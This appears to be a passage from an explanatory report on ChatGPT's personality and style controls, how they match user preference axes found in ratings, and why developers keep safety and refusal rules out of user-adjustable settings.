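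ChatGPT then gained four switches on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis to more, default or less. Together, the seven styles and four switches allow 567 combinations. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) describes the same controls as still in place on 20 October 2026.

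Users can also write custom instructions about tone, level of detail and areas of focus, as OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) explains. These instructions and saved memories can override a personality. Komando warns that a forgotten instruction to be encouraging may undo a blunter style. When someone asks for an email or code, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the request and its context instead of the personality, so a user's setting already matters more in some situations than in others.

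The four switches don't closely match the axes found in ratings. Length is the axis with the best evidence, but none of the switches sets it. People who want shorter answers can write an instruction or choose the Efficient personality, which also makes the tone plainer. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that reducing warmth or enthusiasm should not change the length or completeness of a response, but OpenAI gives only one example answer for each setting and no measurements of how well the settings stay separate.

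Little public evidence shows how much people use these controls. The 2.5% figure for Nerdy counts responses, not people, and a few heavy users could have produced many of them. It also doesn't measure how many people use the current presets. Komando writes that most people have never opened the settings but gives no data.

### How many axes, how many controls and which settings

The number of axes on which people differ limits what controls can achieve, but people may use far fewer controls than there are axes. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model used ten dimensions but showed participants only three at a time. Those participants were paid to consider each statement, unlike chatbot users. If one user in ten opened the settings, and those users had typical tastes, controls that covered 80% of the variation among them would cover 8% across the whole population. The benefit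 would be larger if people with unusual tastes were more likely to open the settings. When preferences along an axis follow a bell curve, the tenth of people furthest from the average account for about 44% of the variation.

A developer can infer some weights from users' choices or past conversations, and so use more axes than it shows them. But each extra weight adds estimation error, and users can't easily correct a setting they can't see.

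There are also settings that developers could build but don't want to offer, and caution is the clearest example. In PRISM, refusals and disclaimers affected some raters' scores much more than others', so a caution slider might please many people. But answering a dangerous request can harm other people, whereas an answer's length and warmth mainly affect the person reading it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's personalities don't change its safety rules or what it can do. So the lack of a caution slider isn't evidence that people agree about caution.

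A developer might let users control part of the axis by allowing them to turn off routine disclaimers while keeping the same rules for refusals. The developer would need to check that turning off disclaimers didn't also make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. Controls that seem unrelated to safety would need similar checks. A persistence slider based on the steering direction described above would mainly make a model more autonomous, and a brevity setting could stop the model from asking a clarifying question that would have prevented a mistake.
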